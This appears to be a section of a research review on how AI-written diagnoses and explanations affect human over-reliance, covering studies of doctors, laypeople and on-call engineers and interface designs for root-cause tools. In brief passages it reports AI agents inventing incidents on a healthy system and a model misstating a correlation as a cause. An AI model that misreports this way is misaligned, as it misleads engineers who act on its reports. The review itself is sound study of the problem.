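Lopez and colleagues tested three models with a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" before the clinician's input. Adding this statement recovered most or all of the true diagnoses lost to misleading input and preserved the benefit of expert input. However, GPT-5 still repeated many of the most dangerous steps.

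If the analyst tells the model her guess first, the model may repeat it with supporting evidence, and she may mistake this for an independent opinion. Lopez and colleagues suggest asking easily swayed models for their answer before telling them anything. But the research described by Columbia suggests that people who read the model's answer first will defer to it. The analyst can avoid both problems by writing down her own hypothesis before reading the model's answer and not showing it to the model until it has answered.

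### How accurate the model has to be

If right hypotheses help and wrong ones hurt, there must be some accuracy at which the two effects cancel out. The earlier formula for the average change in success gives this break-even accuracy. Let b, c and w be the analysts' success rates without help, with a correct hypothesis and with a wrong one. If c is greater than w, help pays on average when q, the share of correct hypotheses, satisfies:

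q > (b − w) / (c − w)

Suppose analysts find the cause 50% of the time on their own, 80% of the time with a correct hypothesis and 20% of the time with a wrong one. The break-even accuracy is then (0.50 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.50, so the model's hypotheses help on average only if more than half of them are correct.

If analysts get better at noticing wrong hypotheses and w rises to 0.35, the break-even accuracy falls to 0.15 / 0.45, or one third. Better use of correct hypotheses couldn't lower it that far, because with w still at 0.20, c would have to be 1.10, and it can't exceed 1.

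SREGym's best agent scored 62.6% under realistic noise, which would exceed both thresholds, but 38.5% on unfamiliar failures, which would exceed only the second. Whether a team should read hypotheses about a new kind of failure could therefore depend on how well its engineers recover from wrong ones, and few teams have measured that.

The formula assumes that b is the same whether the model is right or wrong. Among the family doctors it wasn't, since those without help were right 64% of the time when the hidden suggestion was right and only 30% when it was wrong. In that situation, the gain and the loss each need their own baseline:

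Break-even accuracy = loss when wrong / (gain when right + loss when wrong)

A gain of 17.6 points and a loss of 18.0 give a result of about 51%. Using the doctors' overall unaided rate of 51% for b would have given 56%, because that rate overstates how well they would have done alone on the cases the assistant got wrong. The assistant was right in 62% of all consultations, which fits the small improvement in first diagnoses. The nurses, by contrast, had more to lose because some of the algorithm's mistakes were on patients they assessed well alone.

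The formula also leaves out time, including the time people spend checking a correct hypothesis, and it treats all errors as equally harmful. During an outage, a wrong diagnosis might lead someone to delete data or restart a healthy database, which is worse than still not knowing the cause. If each success lost to a wrong hypothesis matters three times as much as each success gained from a correct one, the break-even accuracy rises from 50% to 75% in the first example and from one third to 60% in the second. The Ohio State researchers make the related point that a good average can hide rare but severe failures.

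Finally, b may change as people get used to the tool. Sánchez cites a before-and-after study of doctors looking for precancerous growths during colonoscopies. After AI had become routine, their detection rate without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. A single study can't rule out other explanations, and Sánchez rates this sort of evidence as weak. But if on-call engineers lost skill in the same way, b would fall and the break-even accuracy might too, so the tool could look more worthwhile partly because the engineers had become worse at working without it.

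## Does the explanatory text help people notice errors?

Explanations give people limited help in noticing errors. Adding reasons to an answer generally makes people more willing to accept it, and the reasons for a wrong answer can look as convincing as the reasons for a right one. People are better at noticing errors when the text contains a flaw they can see or points to evidence they can open.

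To isolate the effect of the explanatory text, researchers have to give two groups the same suggestion and show the text to only one. There are sensible arguments both that the text helps people notice errors and that it makes them miss more.

Showing the reasoning might expose flaws that a reader can check. Suppose the report on the checkout incident states that the team deployed the new version at 14:00 and that pages became slow at 14:08. An engineer who reads both times may ask what happened at 14:08. A report that only named the deployment as the cause would hide the eight-minute gap.

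Fluent reasoning might also make a wrong answer more convincing. For example, an engineer might read that a tax call takes 400 milliseconds, find this a plausible cause of the failure, and stop looking for the real one.

Measuring the share of correct suggestions that people accept and the share of wrong ones they accept (over-reliance) helps to tell these effects apart. If the text exposes flaws, people should accept fewer wrong suggestions but still accept correct ones. If it only persuades, they should accept more of both.

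### Agreement with right and wrong answers

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, with 308 US adults recruited online. Each person answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question, they saw a response from a fictional AI system that was wrong half the time. The response included a paragraph of explanation, three web links, both, or neither. Each participant saw one correct and one incorrect response in each of these four formats. Participants were not told which answers were right.

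The researchers had asked ChatGPT to explain why each answer was correct, including the wrong ones.

| What came with the answer | Agreed with correct answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without links, an explanation made participants 11 points more accurate when Theta was right and 4.6 points less accurate when it was wrong. The interaction (the difference between these two effects) was highly significant, but it could arise even if participants ignored the explanation's content. On a question with two possible answers, anything that makes people agree with a suggestion more often will raise their accuracy when the suggestion is right and lower it when the suggestion is wrong. The 4.6-point rise in over-reliance is small enough that, taken alone,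 it could be due to chance.

More worryingly, participants rated the explanations about equally good at justifying correct answers (5.52 out of 7) and wrong ones (5.51). When the answer was wrong, explanations also raised people's confidence and cut the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%. That drop could be harmful when diagnosing failures, because an engineer with a wrong diagnosis needs to keep asking questions.

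People who saw only Theta's answer agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly, so the wrong answer usually seemed more plausible. This makes the experiment a hard test, but it may be relevant to failures with misleading symptoms.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) examines what happens when readers can't work out the answer themselves. The researchers recruited high-school graduates online, 25 for each of five groups, and gave each person eight problems from a very difficult engineering entrance exam. An AI model had answered half of the problems wrongly. Participants said whether they thought each answer was correct and earned 25 cents each time they were right.

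One group saw only the answer. A second group also saw the full reasoning that the model, DeepSeek R1, wrote before answering, and a third saw a summary of that reasoning. The other two groups saw text that a second model wrote afterwards. One of them saw arguments for the answer, and the other saw arguments both for and against it.

| What came with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
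|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the full reasoning judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, the same as those who saw both sides, while those who saw only the answer judged 53.8% correctly. The full reasoning raised acceptance of correct answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four points. These results only partly support the paper's conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them.

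The paper defines "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. False trust was highest, at 47.3%, in the group that saw no explanation. It was between 40.9% and 43.9% in the other four groups, which doesn't fit the paper's claim that explanations increased false trust.

Over-reliance fell most, from 54.2% to 46.9%, when people saw arguments both for and against an answer. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the difference is roughly seven judgements. The researchers give no significance tests for these results, and a difference this small could easily be chance. The arguments against an answer could also have little substance. In the example the paper prints, the answer is correct, and the case against it mostly lists mistakes someone might have made in the calculation.

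In both experiments, people accepted more than half of the wrong answers even without an explanation, and a one-sided explanation raised that share by only four or five percentage points. The wrong answers themselves seem to have misled people much more than the explanations did. But the explanations also didn't help people reject wrong answers, which is what a team would want from them.

### Flaws that people notice

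Three of the 12 explanations for Theta's wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which is only about half. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one.

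This suggests that people can use the text to catch errors, but the contradictions arose by accident and in only three questions, which may have been easier in other ways. None of the explanations for correct answers contradicted itself, so we don't know whether a contradiction would also lead people to reject a right answer. Participants still accepted about 70% of the answers with self-contradictory explanations, though Kim and colleagues expected most people to be able to spot the contradictions.

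The researchers had first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. One participant noticed that ChatGPT had given two different years for Tesla's first car, questioned it for three more rounds, and found the right answer. But more questioning didn't usually help. When participants repeated their tasks with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking why the answer might be wrong, they submitted the same answer 44 times out of 47.

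Links reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. In the main experiment, adding links to an answer with no explanation lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10 points and slightly raised agreement with correct ones. Adding links to an answer with an explanation lowered agreement with wrong answers by about six points. People agreed with wrong answers least when they saw links without an explanation. They clicked links only slightly less often when there was an explanation, and that difference may be chance, so there is only weak evidence that a satisfying explanation gives people less reason to open the links.

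Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't click. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful and would have done better anyway. The links in the study were real and mostly accurate, but a root-cause report may cite invented evidence. An engineer who saw such a citation without checking it might be reassured.

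Reasoning that looks bad can also be a useful warning. Participants who saw DeepSeek's full reasoning said after each problem whether it had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. When they said yes, they accepted 87% of the answers and were right in 56% of their judgements. When they said no, they accepted 36% and were right in 67%. In the earlier patch-review experiment, a visibly failed investigation also helped people judge an incorrect patch more accurately.

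A polished summary might remove such warnings. Participants who found a summary unhelpful accepted even fewer answers, 25%, but were right only 58% of the time, so they were less accurate about which answers to doubt. The groups were small and self-selected, so this effect is only a possibility. If it is real, it would matter for root-cause tools, which usually give engineers a tidy report that leaves out the agent's false starts.

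Software professionals may be good at noticing a false statement in a short explanation. Akbarova, Dobslaw and Feldt (2026), in *Understanding on the Edge*, asked 27 of them to rate explanations of why two similar inputs to a program produced different results. The survey didn't mention that GPT-4.1 had written the explanations, each at most 150 characters long. One of the 20 explanations contained an invented claim, and its ratings were unusually low, with a median of 2 out of 5 for usefulness and 3 for correctness. But a 3 meant neither agreeing nor disagreeing that the explanation was correct, so many participants seem to have been unsure. They also had the inputs and outputs right above the text, which made checking much easier than it is during an outage.

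### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

The most encouraging result comes from a randomized trial by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. In the trial, 101 US radiologists each read 20 cases, with a short description and one or two scans per case, and typed in their own diagnoses. One group worked without a language model, and the others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

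| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy compared with no support (95% interval) | Followed GPT-4 when it was right | Followed GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answer | 75% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 65% (first item) | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

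The ranges in the last two columns depend on whether the explanation was correct. For example, GPT-4 sometimes gave the right diagnosis for a wrong reason.

Step-by-step reasoning was the only format that clearly beat working without support. It beat the brief answer by 7.2 points and the ranked list by 9.7. Spitzer and colleagues believe radiologists could follow the reasoning, compare it with their own knowledge, and reject the diagnosis if something was wrong.

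The last column doesn't support this explanation very well. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a brief answer, though the reasoning may have made them more willing to accept correct ones. They also accepted correct diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning was wrong (94.0%) than when it was right (90.8%). Perhaps they recognized the diagnosis and didn't mind how GPT-4 had reached it, but one wouldn't expect this result if they were checking each step.

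Radiologists who saw the ranked list did badly when GPT-4's first choice was wrong, which is surprising because doctors use such lists to avoid fixing on one idea. The first choice was wrong in seven cases, and in three the correct diagnosis was second on the list. The researchers suggest that a list of five can look complete, so readers stop thinking of other possibilities. But GPT-4 got different cases wrong in each format, and the list may have had more mistakes that radiologists would have made without it. The family doctors in Madrid often made the same mistakes as the assistant when they couldn't see its suggestions.

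A more basic problem with comparing the formats is that asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its diagnoses as well as its explanations, so the group with the best explanations also had the most accurate advice. Radiologists were right about 90% of the time when GPT-4's diagnosis was correct. When it was wrong, they followed it 30% of the time, so they were right at most 70% of the time, and possibly much less often. Step-by-step reasoning gave one more correct diagnosis in every 20 cases than the brief answer did. By a rough calculation, that alone would raise radiologists' accuracy by between 1 and 4.5 points, out of the observed 7.2-point advantage. Compared with the first item on the ranked list, it gave three more correct diagnoses in every 20 cases, which would add between 3 and 13.5 points and could explain the whole 9.7-point advantage.

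Spitzer and colleagues dealt with this problem in two ways. One was a regression that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, and step-by-step reasoning still came out ahead. The other was to keep only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in all three formats. There the advantage disappeared. Radiologists were apparently right 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the ranked list, 89.6% with the brief answer and 77.6% without support. (The sentence that reports these figures is garbled, so this is the most likely reading.)

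The researchers reply, fairly, that this restriction excludes the cases where the advice made the biggest difference. The percentages are consistent with a set of only eight cases, and accuracy above 90% suggests that GPT-4 was right in all or nearly all of them. We therefore can't learn much about error detection from the restricted analysis either. It does show that the format made little difference when the advice was equally good.

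The trial is good evidence that doctors do better with step-by-step advice than with none, but much weaker evidence that the reasoning caused the improvement. Even the best group was less accurate than GPT-4 alone, so its gain could have come entirely from accepting more correct diagnoses.

### Reassurance from any text at all

Explanations might reassure people simply by being there. The most direct test of this idea, *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), used language models in place of human readers, so its results only suggest how people might respond.

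The study used a conventional program to predict a household's electricity use for the coming week. SHAP, a standard method, scored how much each input pushed the prediction up or down. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned these scores into short narratives that had been rated highly for clarity and plausibility in earlier tests. The same two models then acted as judges. They always saw the prediction and its inputs, but saw the narrative only in some conditions.

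In the most important experiment, the researchers corrupted some of the inputs so that recent electricity use looked too low in cold seasons and too high in warm ones, which led the program to make bad predictions. The judges had to say whether each prediction was reliable. They caught 30% of the bad predictions without a narrative, but only 15% with one. They also called good predictions reliable slightly more often with a narrative (98.3% versus 95.0%), so the narratives seem to have made them less suspicious in general.

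The narratives accurately described how the program had used its inputs, but they didn't mention that the inputs made no sense for the season. An agent could make the same mistake during an outage by explaining a processor graph without noticing that the monitoring system had stopped updating it. The explanation would match the graph, and the engineer might be less likely to ask whether the graph was right.

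Another experiment tested whether the narrative's content mattered by including a placebo, a narrative about a different week. Judges saw the real narrative, the placebo, or no narrative. They estimated the size of the prediction's error and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. If the judges had been checking the text against the data, they should have found the placebo useless or suspicious.

| Text shown | Accuracy | Mean confidence |
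|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Real narrative | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Narrative about another week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Neither kind of narrative clearly changed accuracy. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raises confidence regardless of its content. This is plausible, but their evidence is thin. The real narrative raised confidence significantly, while the placebo just missed significance (p = 0.051). The two didn't differ significantly, but that doesn't prove they work equally well. The increases were also tiny, at most 0.14 on a five-point scale.

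The researchers suspect that people would be swayed even more, because fluent writing affects them strongly. In the experiment with Theta, people became more confident by about half a point out of seven when an explanation accompanied a wrong answer, but that experiment had no placebo. It would be fairly easy to run a similar test with engineers by attaching a report about a different incident to some of the tickets and counting how many people noticed.

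### When a reader can check the reasoning

Differences in what readers could check may help explain these results. Someone who reads that 213 million is more than two thirds of 430 million can spot the mistake with simple arithmetic. A high-school graduate reading a page of advanced physics may be unable to find the faulty step, which leaves the text's fluency as one of the few things they can judge. A link helps readers who open it, provided the linked page is accurate.

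Parts of this account have some support. Random assignment showed that links reduced over-reliance, although it didn't show that clicking was the reason. The effect of contradictions rests on three questions. The evidence on readers' knowledge comes from Palod and colleagues, who asked participants before each answer whether they knew how to solve the problem:

| What participants said | Accuracy with the answer only | Accuracy with some kind of explanation |
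|---|---|---|
| I know the answer immediately | 80.0% | 61.5–79.2% |
| I might solve it given more time | 47.4% | 51.8–64.0% |
| I cannot solve it | 46.7% | 51.2–58.9% |

People who already knew the answer did best without an explanation, and those who thought they might solve the problem with more time improved the most. Partial knowledge plausibly helps someone follow an argument and test it, but that explains less well why people who couldn't solve the problem also improved. The researchers had recruited people who would find the problems too hard, so the group that knew the answer was probably very small.

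The radiologists' results don't fit this account well either. They had the expertise to check GPT-4's reasoning, but they rejected wrong diagnoses no more often when they could see it. Experts may notice a wrong diagnosis from the scan itself and so have little need for the reasoning. None of these experiments gave readers the same explanation while randomly varying whether they could check it, so the account's central claim is untested.

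If it is right, the benefit to an engineer will depend on the kind of mistake in the report. She can catch invented evidence by looking it up, and she might notice a contradiction in the times by reading carefully. But if the report relies on accurate evidence that fits other causes equally well, like the slow tax call, she could check every sentence, find them all true, and become more confident in the wrong cause.

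## Which interface features help analysts test a hypothesis?

In experiments, two interface features have made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions. One shows evidence for and against every option without recommending any, and the other interrupts people so that they think before accepting a suggestion. But the participants were laypeople doing short tasks, and both features failed in other experiments. In root-cause analysis, researchers have mostly tested the quality of AI-generated reports, not what engineers do with them.

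| Feature | Error it should prevent | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Links from claims to raw data | Believing invented or misread evidence | Helped people with factual questions; for root causes, only engineers' comments |
| Rival hypotheses written by the system | Stopping at the first plausible cause | Graded by a language model on real incidents |
| Evidence on every option, with no recommendation | Anchoring on the machine's choice | Two experiments with laypeople, one positive and one not |
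| Stated confidence | Trusting weak hypotheses as much as strong ones | Mixed results with people; for root causes, tests of the scores only |
| Option to give no answer | Acting on a guess | Tests of models only |
| Committing to a view first, or waiting | Accepting a suggestion without thinking | Worked in one lay experiment, failed in a psychiatric one |

### Links from claims to raw evidence

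A link lets the analyst compare a claim with the record it came from. *Log-Insight* (Garcia-Hernandez, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool at Huawei that makes this comparison quick. Half an hour of an incident there can produce over two million log lines, far more than the company's language model can read. Ordinary code therefore samples the logs, groups similar lines and separates errors from successes. It flags any value, such as a machine's address or a software version, that appears in more than 1% of the errors and is over three times as common among errors as among successes. The language model uses these figures to write a ranked list of hypotheses.

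Every report has a "Forensic Evidence" section with the exact log templates (log lines with the variable parts blanked out) and percentages behind each hypothesis. One entry lists a machine address that appears in 15.3% of error logs and 0.0% of success logs. An engineer can confirm this in under 30 seconds by querying the log database.

Rerunning a query can confirm a percentage, but not a cause. In the paper's example, a software version appeared in 26.5% of the error logs and none of the success logs, and the language model wrote that this version was "responsible for 26.5% of errors". An engineer who reran the query would get the same percentage even if the version hadn't caused any of the errors, since everyone using it might have happened to connect to the failing machines.

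Garcia-Hernandez and colleagues ran the tool ten times on each of 11 past incidents and used a second language model to compare its hypotheses with the engineers' findings. The correct cause was among the first three hypotheses in over 90% of runs. In some of the other runs, the model had the decisive signal in its input but emphasized a more interesting explanation. The operations team said they were willing to use the tool mainly because they could verify the evidence, but nobody measured whether this helped them catch more wrong hypotheses.

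In the experiment on factual questions, links reduced over-reliance even though most people never clicked on one. Citations may not help doctors in the same way. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) warns that the mere presence of a citation can reassure people, so they skip the scrutiny it was meant to prompt. The study's results on resisting the model's advice come from only 48 decisions, 23 of them with citations, so the size of this risk is unknown.

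Whether a feature helps probably depends largely on how much work it takes to check a claim. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five earlier studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A link to a dashboard with 40 graphs doesn't save that effort. A better interface would link each claim to a saved query that returns one number, and show what number would count against the claim. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, describes earlier work in which the explanations came with links but no account of how the linked sources supported the prediction.

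Links to similar past incidents need more care. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people relied more on wrong recommendations when the explanation contained examples, although the examples seemed to make the predictions easier to interpret. Seeing an old incident with the same symptoms could similarly lead an engineer to assume that the cause is the same.

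### Rival hypotheses

A report with only one hypothesis gives the analyst nothing to compare it with. Bi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *JustDiag!*, built a system that keeps several hypotheses open during the investigation. It breaks each one into claims that the telemetry could confirm or refute, then sends specialized agents to check them. They mark each claim as supported, contradicted or lacking sufficient evidence. The system ranks the hypotheses by a simple count:

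Score = supporting verdicts − contradicting verdicts

The engineer gets the leading hypothesis, the alternatives that remain plausible, any conflicting evidence, and the check that would best separate them.

The count weights all support equally, which is a weakness. In the checkout incident, "the tax call is slow" would add a full point to the deployment explanation, although it fits the other explanation equally well. Bi and colleagues ask for claims that distinguish between hypotheses, but a claim that doesn't would still count.

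In a test on 66 real incidents from a large data centre, adding these features raised the system's score for the final answer from 51.0 to 57.7 and its score for the quality of the investigation from 44.0 to 50.5. GPT-5.4 graded the results against engineers' write-ups. The second improvement is less impressive because GPT-5.4 gave credit for showing alternatives and stating uncertainty, which the features were designed to produce. The features also increased the average investigation time from 5.3 to 7.6 minutes.

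It's unclear whether the rival hypotheses caused the improvement in the answers. In a smaller test on ten incidents, removing the competition between hypotheses raised the answer score slightly, from 53.6 to 55.8. Considering two hypotheses scored higher (63.6) than considering four (53.2), which took about 20 minutes. Ten incidents are too few to be conclusive. If rival hypotheses don't make the model more accurate, their value must come from how readers use them, which the evaluation didn't measure because no engineers took part.

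In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), participants who saw the AI's suggestion contrasted with a second option followed wrong suggestions about as often as those who saw only the suggestion. The researchers think this may be because the second option was even worse whenever the suggestion was wrong. A root-cause tool that has to produce an alternative could easily offer a similarly weak one, which would make its main suggestion look better.

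### Evidence without a recommendation

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes "evaluative AI", in which the person chooses which hypotheses to consider and the system supplies evidence for and against each. Most decision aids instead recommend an answer and then give reasons for it. With evaluative AI, an engineer who suspected the network would ask about it and get evidence on both sides. This should prevent anchoring on the system's choice, because the system doesn't recommend one. Miller accepts that recommendations may still be best for some purposes, such as making decisions at scale.

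Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested a version of this with 302 people recruited online. Each person judged whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price, using six features such as age and location. A statistical model had classified half of the houses wrongly. It also calculated the weight of each piece of evidence e for each hypothesis h:

Weight = log [ P(e | h) / P(e | not h) ]

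This is the logarithm of the evidence ratio in the earlier Bayes calculation. The slow tax call, with a ratio of about 1, has a weight of about zero. If checkout stayed slow on the old version, the ratio of 0.05/0.90 would give the deployment a weight of about −1.3 (in base 10). A display of these weights would show at once that the tax call doesn't matter, provided the probabilities are right, but nobody has the data to estimate them well for an unusual outage.

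| What participants saw | Agreed with the model when it was right | Agreed with the model when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and the evidence on it | 82.2% | 73.9% |
| The same evidence, with the recommendation hidden | 58.8% | 54.2% |
| Evidence on all three prices, with no recommendation | 75.6% | 53.3% |

Hiding a recommendation naturally makes people agree with it less. Encouragingly, people who saw evidence on all three prices instead still agreed with right answers almost as often, and they took no longer. Their agreement was 22 points higher when the model was right than when it was wrong, compared with 8 points for people who saw the recommendation.

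The approach doesn't protect people from misleading evidence. The correct answer for one house was a high price, but all the evidence pointed to a medium price and strongly against a high one. All the participants who saw that evidence chose medium.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reported a less favourable result from 375 people in Germany. Participants used 20 facts about each of four strangers to estimate the probability that the stranger earned more than the median income. The score is the average squared error of these probabilities, so lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25.

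| Help | Mean error score | Mean time per person judged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 s |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 s |
| Evidence for and against, always visible | 0.185 | 56 s |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 s |
| Evidence for and against, behind two buttons | 0.230 | 52 s |

The last row shows Kornowicz's version of evaluative AI. It had the worst average, but the groups didn't differ significantly in accuracy, so the experiment shows no clear benefit or harm. People using it took significantly longer than people working alone. Only 57 of the 91 people in that group opened the evidence in every round.

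The buttons are one possible reason for the difference between the two experiments, since Le and colleagues showed the evidence automatically. That would suggest putting counter-evidence where people can't miss it. But the German group that always saw the evidence didn't clearly benefit either. The German participants also had more facts to weigh, and each made only four judgements, so chance could have affected the results a lot.

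We can learn little from either experiment about experts or about evidence written by a language model. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) demonstrates the approach for diagnosing skin cancer, which is closer to expert work, but it presents a tool rather than a trial. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) suggests that the approach suits high-stakes work by experts who have time to explore the options. On-call engineers are experts doing high-stakes work, but they often lack that time.

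### Stated confidence

A confidence figure should help the analyst decide how thoroughly to check a hypothesis. It can do this only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the hypotheses labelled "80%" are right.

*PACE-LM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to score root-cause hypotheses without access to the inner workings of the model that wrote them. A second language model receives the incident, the proposed cause and records of similar past incidents with known causes. It first rates whether those records give it enough evidence to judge the incident, then rates the proposed cause against them. A final step combines the two ratings into one score in the way that best matches past results. The paper reports that the scores are calibrated.

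Their standard measure of error sorts the hypotheses into groups by stated confidence. It takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps according to the size of the groups:

Calibration error = Σ (share of hypotheses in the group) × |accuracy − confidence|

Suppose a model writes 100 hypotheses. It gives 40 of them a 90% chance of being right, and 28 (70%) are right. It gives the other 60 a 30% chance, and 15 (25%) are right. The calibration error is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.11.

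A low calibration error doesn't guarantee useful scores. In this example, 43 of the 100 hypotheses are right, close to the 43.4% that Zhang and colleagues measured for GPT-4 on cloud incidents. A tool that labelled every hypothesis "43%" would have a calibration error of zero, but the engineer couldn't use its scores to decide which hypotheses to doubt. The scores in the example are overconfident but more useful, because they separate a fairly reliable group of hypotheses from a poor one.

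*PACE-LM* studies the confidence scores themselves and doesn't test whether engineers would use them well. Experiments that show people a model's confidence have had mixed results. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries in online shopping, cites an earlier experiment in which showing a model's confidence helped users trust it to the right degree. In the cognitive forcing experiment described below, one of the two ordinary designs that did worse included a confidence message.

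### The option to give no answer

A confidence score is more useful if the tool can withhold weak hypotheses. In the earlier illustration, analysts find the cause 50% of the time alone, 80% with a correct hypothesis and 20% with a wrong one. If they saw all 100 hypotheses from the example above, their success rate would fall to about 46%. If they saw only the 40 in the more reliable group and worked alone on the rest, it would rise to about 55%. This assumes that analysts working alone would do equally well on both groups, which is optimistic, since incidents the model gets wrong are probably harder for people too.

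*JustDiag!* can end an investigation as "stalled" or "need more evidence". In one incident, a surge of connections came with heavy load and signs of disk trouble. The version without rival hypotheses marked the case as resolved, with the disk as the cause. The full system rated an application overloaded by the connections as the more likely cause, but kept the storage explanation open and identified the missing check. This report is less decisive but more useful. However, the system marked only three of the 66 incidents as stalled, which is too few to show that it stops at the right times.

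Sometimes the right answer is that nothing has failed. Dalal, Sara and colleagues (2026), in *Causely*, asked four AI agents about a demonstration shop with and without a fault. Some agents reported nonexistent incidents on the healthy system. Claude Code averaged 348 seconds per question about the healthy system, compared with 92 seconds for the broken one. With a map of the system's dependencies and likely causes, one agent stopped inventing incidents and another invented them half as often. The researchers work for the company that sells this map, and they tested only one small application. Still, any tool can use a report template that allows the answer "nothing is wrong" instead of requiring a root cause.

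### Committing to a view first

A tool can also make the analyst stop and think before accepting a suggestion, which researchers call cognitive forcing. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people recruited online. Each person saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and was sometimes wrong.

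Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The three forcing designs made people request the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or choose their own answer first and revise it afterwards. Together, the forcing designs significantly reduced over-reliance, but people still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone.

Choosing an answer before reading the AI's report is the most relevant approach for root-cause analysis. An engineer who has already written "something else is running on that machine" has a hypothesis to compare with the report, while one who has only waited 30 seconds may not.

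Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. During an outage, an engineer who resents the extra step could type "unknown" and move on, and the tool couldn't easily prevent this.

Forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs didn't reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Le and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, note that radiologists who judged first were less likely to use the AI's advice even when the AI was more accurate, so some of the drop in over-reliance may come with more under-reliance.

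How the tool responds to an engineer's guess also matters. In the experiment with contrasting options, some participants chose first and then read why the AI's choice was better than theirs. They followed wrong suggestions about as often as people who hadn't chosen first. The researchers suspect that people find an argument against their own answer especially persuasive. A root-cause tool that rebutted the engineer's guess might undo the benefit of asking for it. Asking what evidence would change her mind seems safer, and *First Impressions* cites a study of diabetes prediction in which guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy.

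### Why a list of hypotheses might backfire

The radiology trial conflicts with the case for showing several hypotheses. People who saw a ranked list of five diagnoses followed GPT-4's wrong first choice far more often than people who saw a single brief answer. However, GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, which alone could explain the result. The reasons given below for why the list itself might have misled people are conjecture.

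Ranking may encourage over-reliance, because the first item on a ranked list is a recommendation. The four items below it may strengthen that recommendation by giving the impression that somebody has considered the alternatives and found them less likely. Over-reliance fell with the house-price display, which had no such ranking. However, people in the debugging experiment did well even though the wrong hypothesis always came first. They had only two hypotheses to consider, and instructions for testing both.

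The short justifications may have made each diagnosis sound reasonable without giving readers much to check. The list may also have lacked counter-evidence. Readers can't narrow down five diagnoses if each comes only with a reason in its favour. This would also fit the house-price result, since that display included evidence against every option. But it wouldn't explain why showing evidence for and against had no clear benefit in Germany.

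An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by giving everyone the same five hypotheses and randomly varying whether the list is ranked or shuffled, whether the justifications are short or detailed, and whether they include counter-evidence. It would need many participants because there would be eight versions. Until someone runs it, a short, unranked list with evidence against each item is a reasonable choice.

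### The checkout report, redesigned

The original report gave the deployment as the cause and included an instruction to undo it. The version below uses the same records to show how the report might look with the better-supported features.

Before the report opens, the engineer sees the alert and a graph of page load times. She can use an optional text box to record what she suspects and what would change her mind. The report then begins: "Cause not established. Checkout pages slowed from a third of a second to three seconds at 14:08."

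| | The new version is slow | Something else is using up a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for | Both machines got the new version at 14:00, shortly before the slowdown | The slowdown was sudden and didn't coincide with the deployment |
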